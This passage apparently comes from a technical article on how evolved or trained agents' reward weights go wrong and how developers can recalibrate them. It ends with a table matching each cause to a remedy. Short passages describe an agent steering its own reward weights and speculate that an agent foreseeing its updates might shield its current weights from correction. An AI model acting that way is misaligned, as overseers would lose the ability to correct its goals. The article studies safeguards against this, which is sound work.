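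The choice of step size has better evidence behind it. Bailey found that large steps drove the weights to their limits, and Giannakakis and colleagues found that simulated foragers evolved slower learning when feedback was noisier. Suppose the best coin weight falls by 0.01 between updates, and each update moves the agent's weight a fraction β of the way towards a noisy estimate of the best one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent's weight eventually lags the best one by 0.01/β, with a random error of 0.2 × √(β/(2 − β)). A larger β therefore reduces the lag but increases the random error.

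| Fraction moved per update (β) | Lag | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The slowest rule nearly always lags behind the best weight, and the fastest mostly follows noise. But if the best weight fell by 0.1 between updates, the fastest of the three would do best, with a typical error of about 0.21.

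A fast rule is also easier for the agent to steer. Suppose an agent collects ten coins a day and can raise its coin weight by β by spending one day gathering extra coins, giving up 1 in other reward. It then earns 10β more reward every day. If β is 0.01, the agent takes ten days to recover the reward it gave up, and if β is 0.1, it takes one. Bailey found no sign of this among the Ents, but an Ent's extra coins change only its offspring's weights.

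The obvious defence is to base updates on something the agent's choices can't easily distort, such as independently measured fitness. Another is to have the agent judge its plans by its present weights, so that it gains nothing from raising them. This is also untested here, and an agent that could foresee its updates might then try to protect its present weights from correction.

Limits on individual weights are simple to add. The Ents had them, but Bailey didn't test different limits. A limit is best set below the point where harm begins. For the agent that had ten hours to divide between foraging and coins, a cap of 0.158 on the coin weight would prevent all the harm, but the agent couldn't respond fully if coins became valuable.

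A lower limit on a weight can protect a component that may matter again. With a lower limit of 0.2 on the food weight, Ents that had come to live on the weaker vitamins could bring that weight back to 0.3 in 11 upward steps instead of 28.

Variety helps protect a population against changes in its environment. In Lo and Zhao's model, a minority better suited to the new environment takes over sooner if it starts out more common. If that minority grows 8% more slowly before the change, keeping it at 1% of the population lowers average growth by only 0.08%. But selection would keep removing the minority, so the designer would have to keep replacing its members.

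The reward weights also have to vary between agents, and that variation has to affect behaviour, which it can't do among Ents that share one network. For a single artificial agent, developers could instead train several copies with different reward weights in simulation and compare their fitness.

The most direct safeguard is to recalibrate the weights periodically. The developers repeat the test of raising and lowering each weight, then reset it to the value that gives the best fitness. Sorg and colleagues and Hu and colleagues showed in simulations that continual correction towards a true reward can work. Occasional resets of a self-adjusting agent extend this idea but have not been tested.

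Developers can use the step size to help decide how often to recalibrate. If a weight is 0.05 below the level at which it becomes harmful and moves by at most 0.01 per update, it will take at least five updates to reach that level. If the world is also changing, the harmful level may move, as it did when the ten-hour agent got more time, so the developers should recalibrate sooner.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

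| Cause of the error | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes faster than the weight | Use larger steps, or reset the weight after a known change | With the world held still, behaviour settles sooner than before |
| The error costs too little for selection to correct | Set the weight by hand if it could matter later; otherwise leave it | Fitness improves in a more demanding environment |
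| Other behaviour makes up for the error | Correct the weight and retrain the whole agent | A new agent trained on the corrected reward does at least as well as the old one |
| The agent rarely meets the resource | Give the resource to some copies of the agent | The component now occurs often, and repeated runs reach similar weights |
| The measure of success is faulty | Repair it with people's comparisons, and keep the agent near a good reference policy meanwhile | A measure that played no part in the repair improves too |
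| The reward was designed for other situations | Use inverse reward design, or ask for rewards written for the missing situations | The agent avoids unfamiliar dangers and still finds useful new resources |
| Recent training leaves out conflicts between objectives | Add the conflicts back in realistic proportions | The agent's choices in those conflicts return to what people want |
| Raters reward a means as though it were an end | Include episodes in which the agent lingers at the intermediate step | The agent still moves on to the goal after much longer training |
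| Optimisation goes beyond what the proxy can support | Add a reference-policy penalty, or stop training earlier | Fitness no longer falls while the proxy rises |
| The agent has gained time or ability | Search for the best weights again | Raising or lowering any weight no longer improves the upgraded agent's fitness |
| The agent influences its own weights | Use smaller steps and base updates on independently measured fitness | Weights stay steady when nothing in the world has changed |
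| The reward is right but the policy pursues something else | Vary the training situations and leave the weights alone | The agent earns high reward in new situations |
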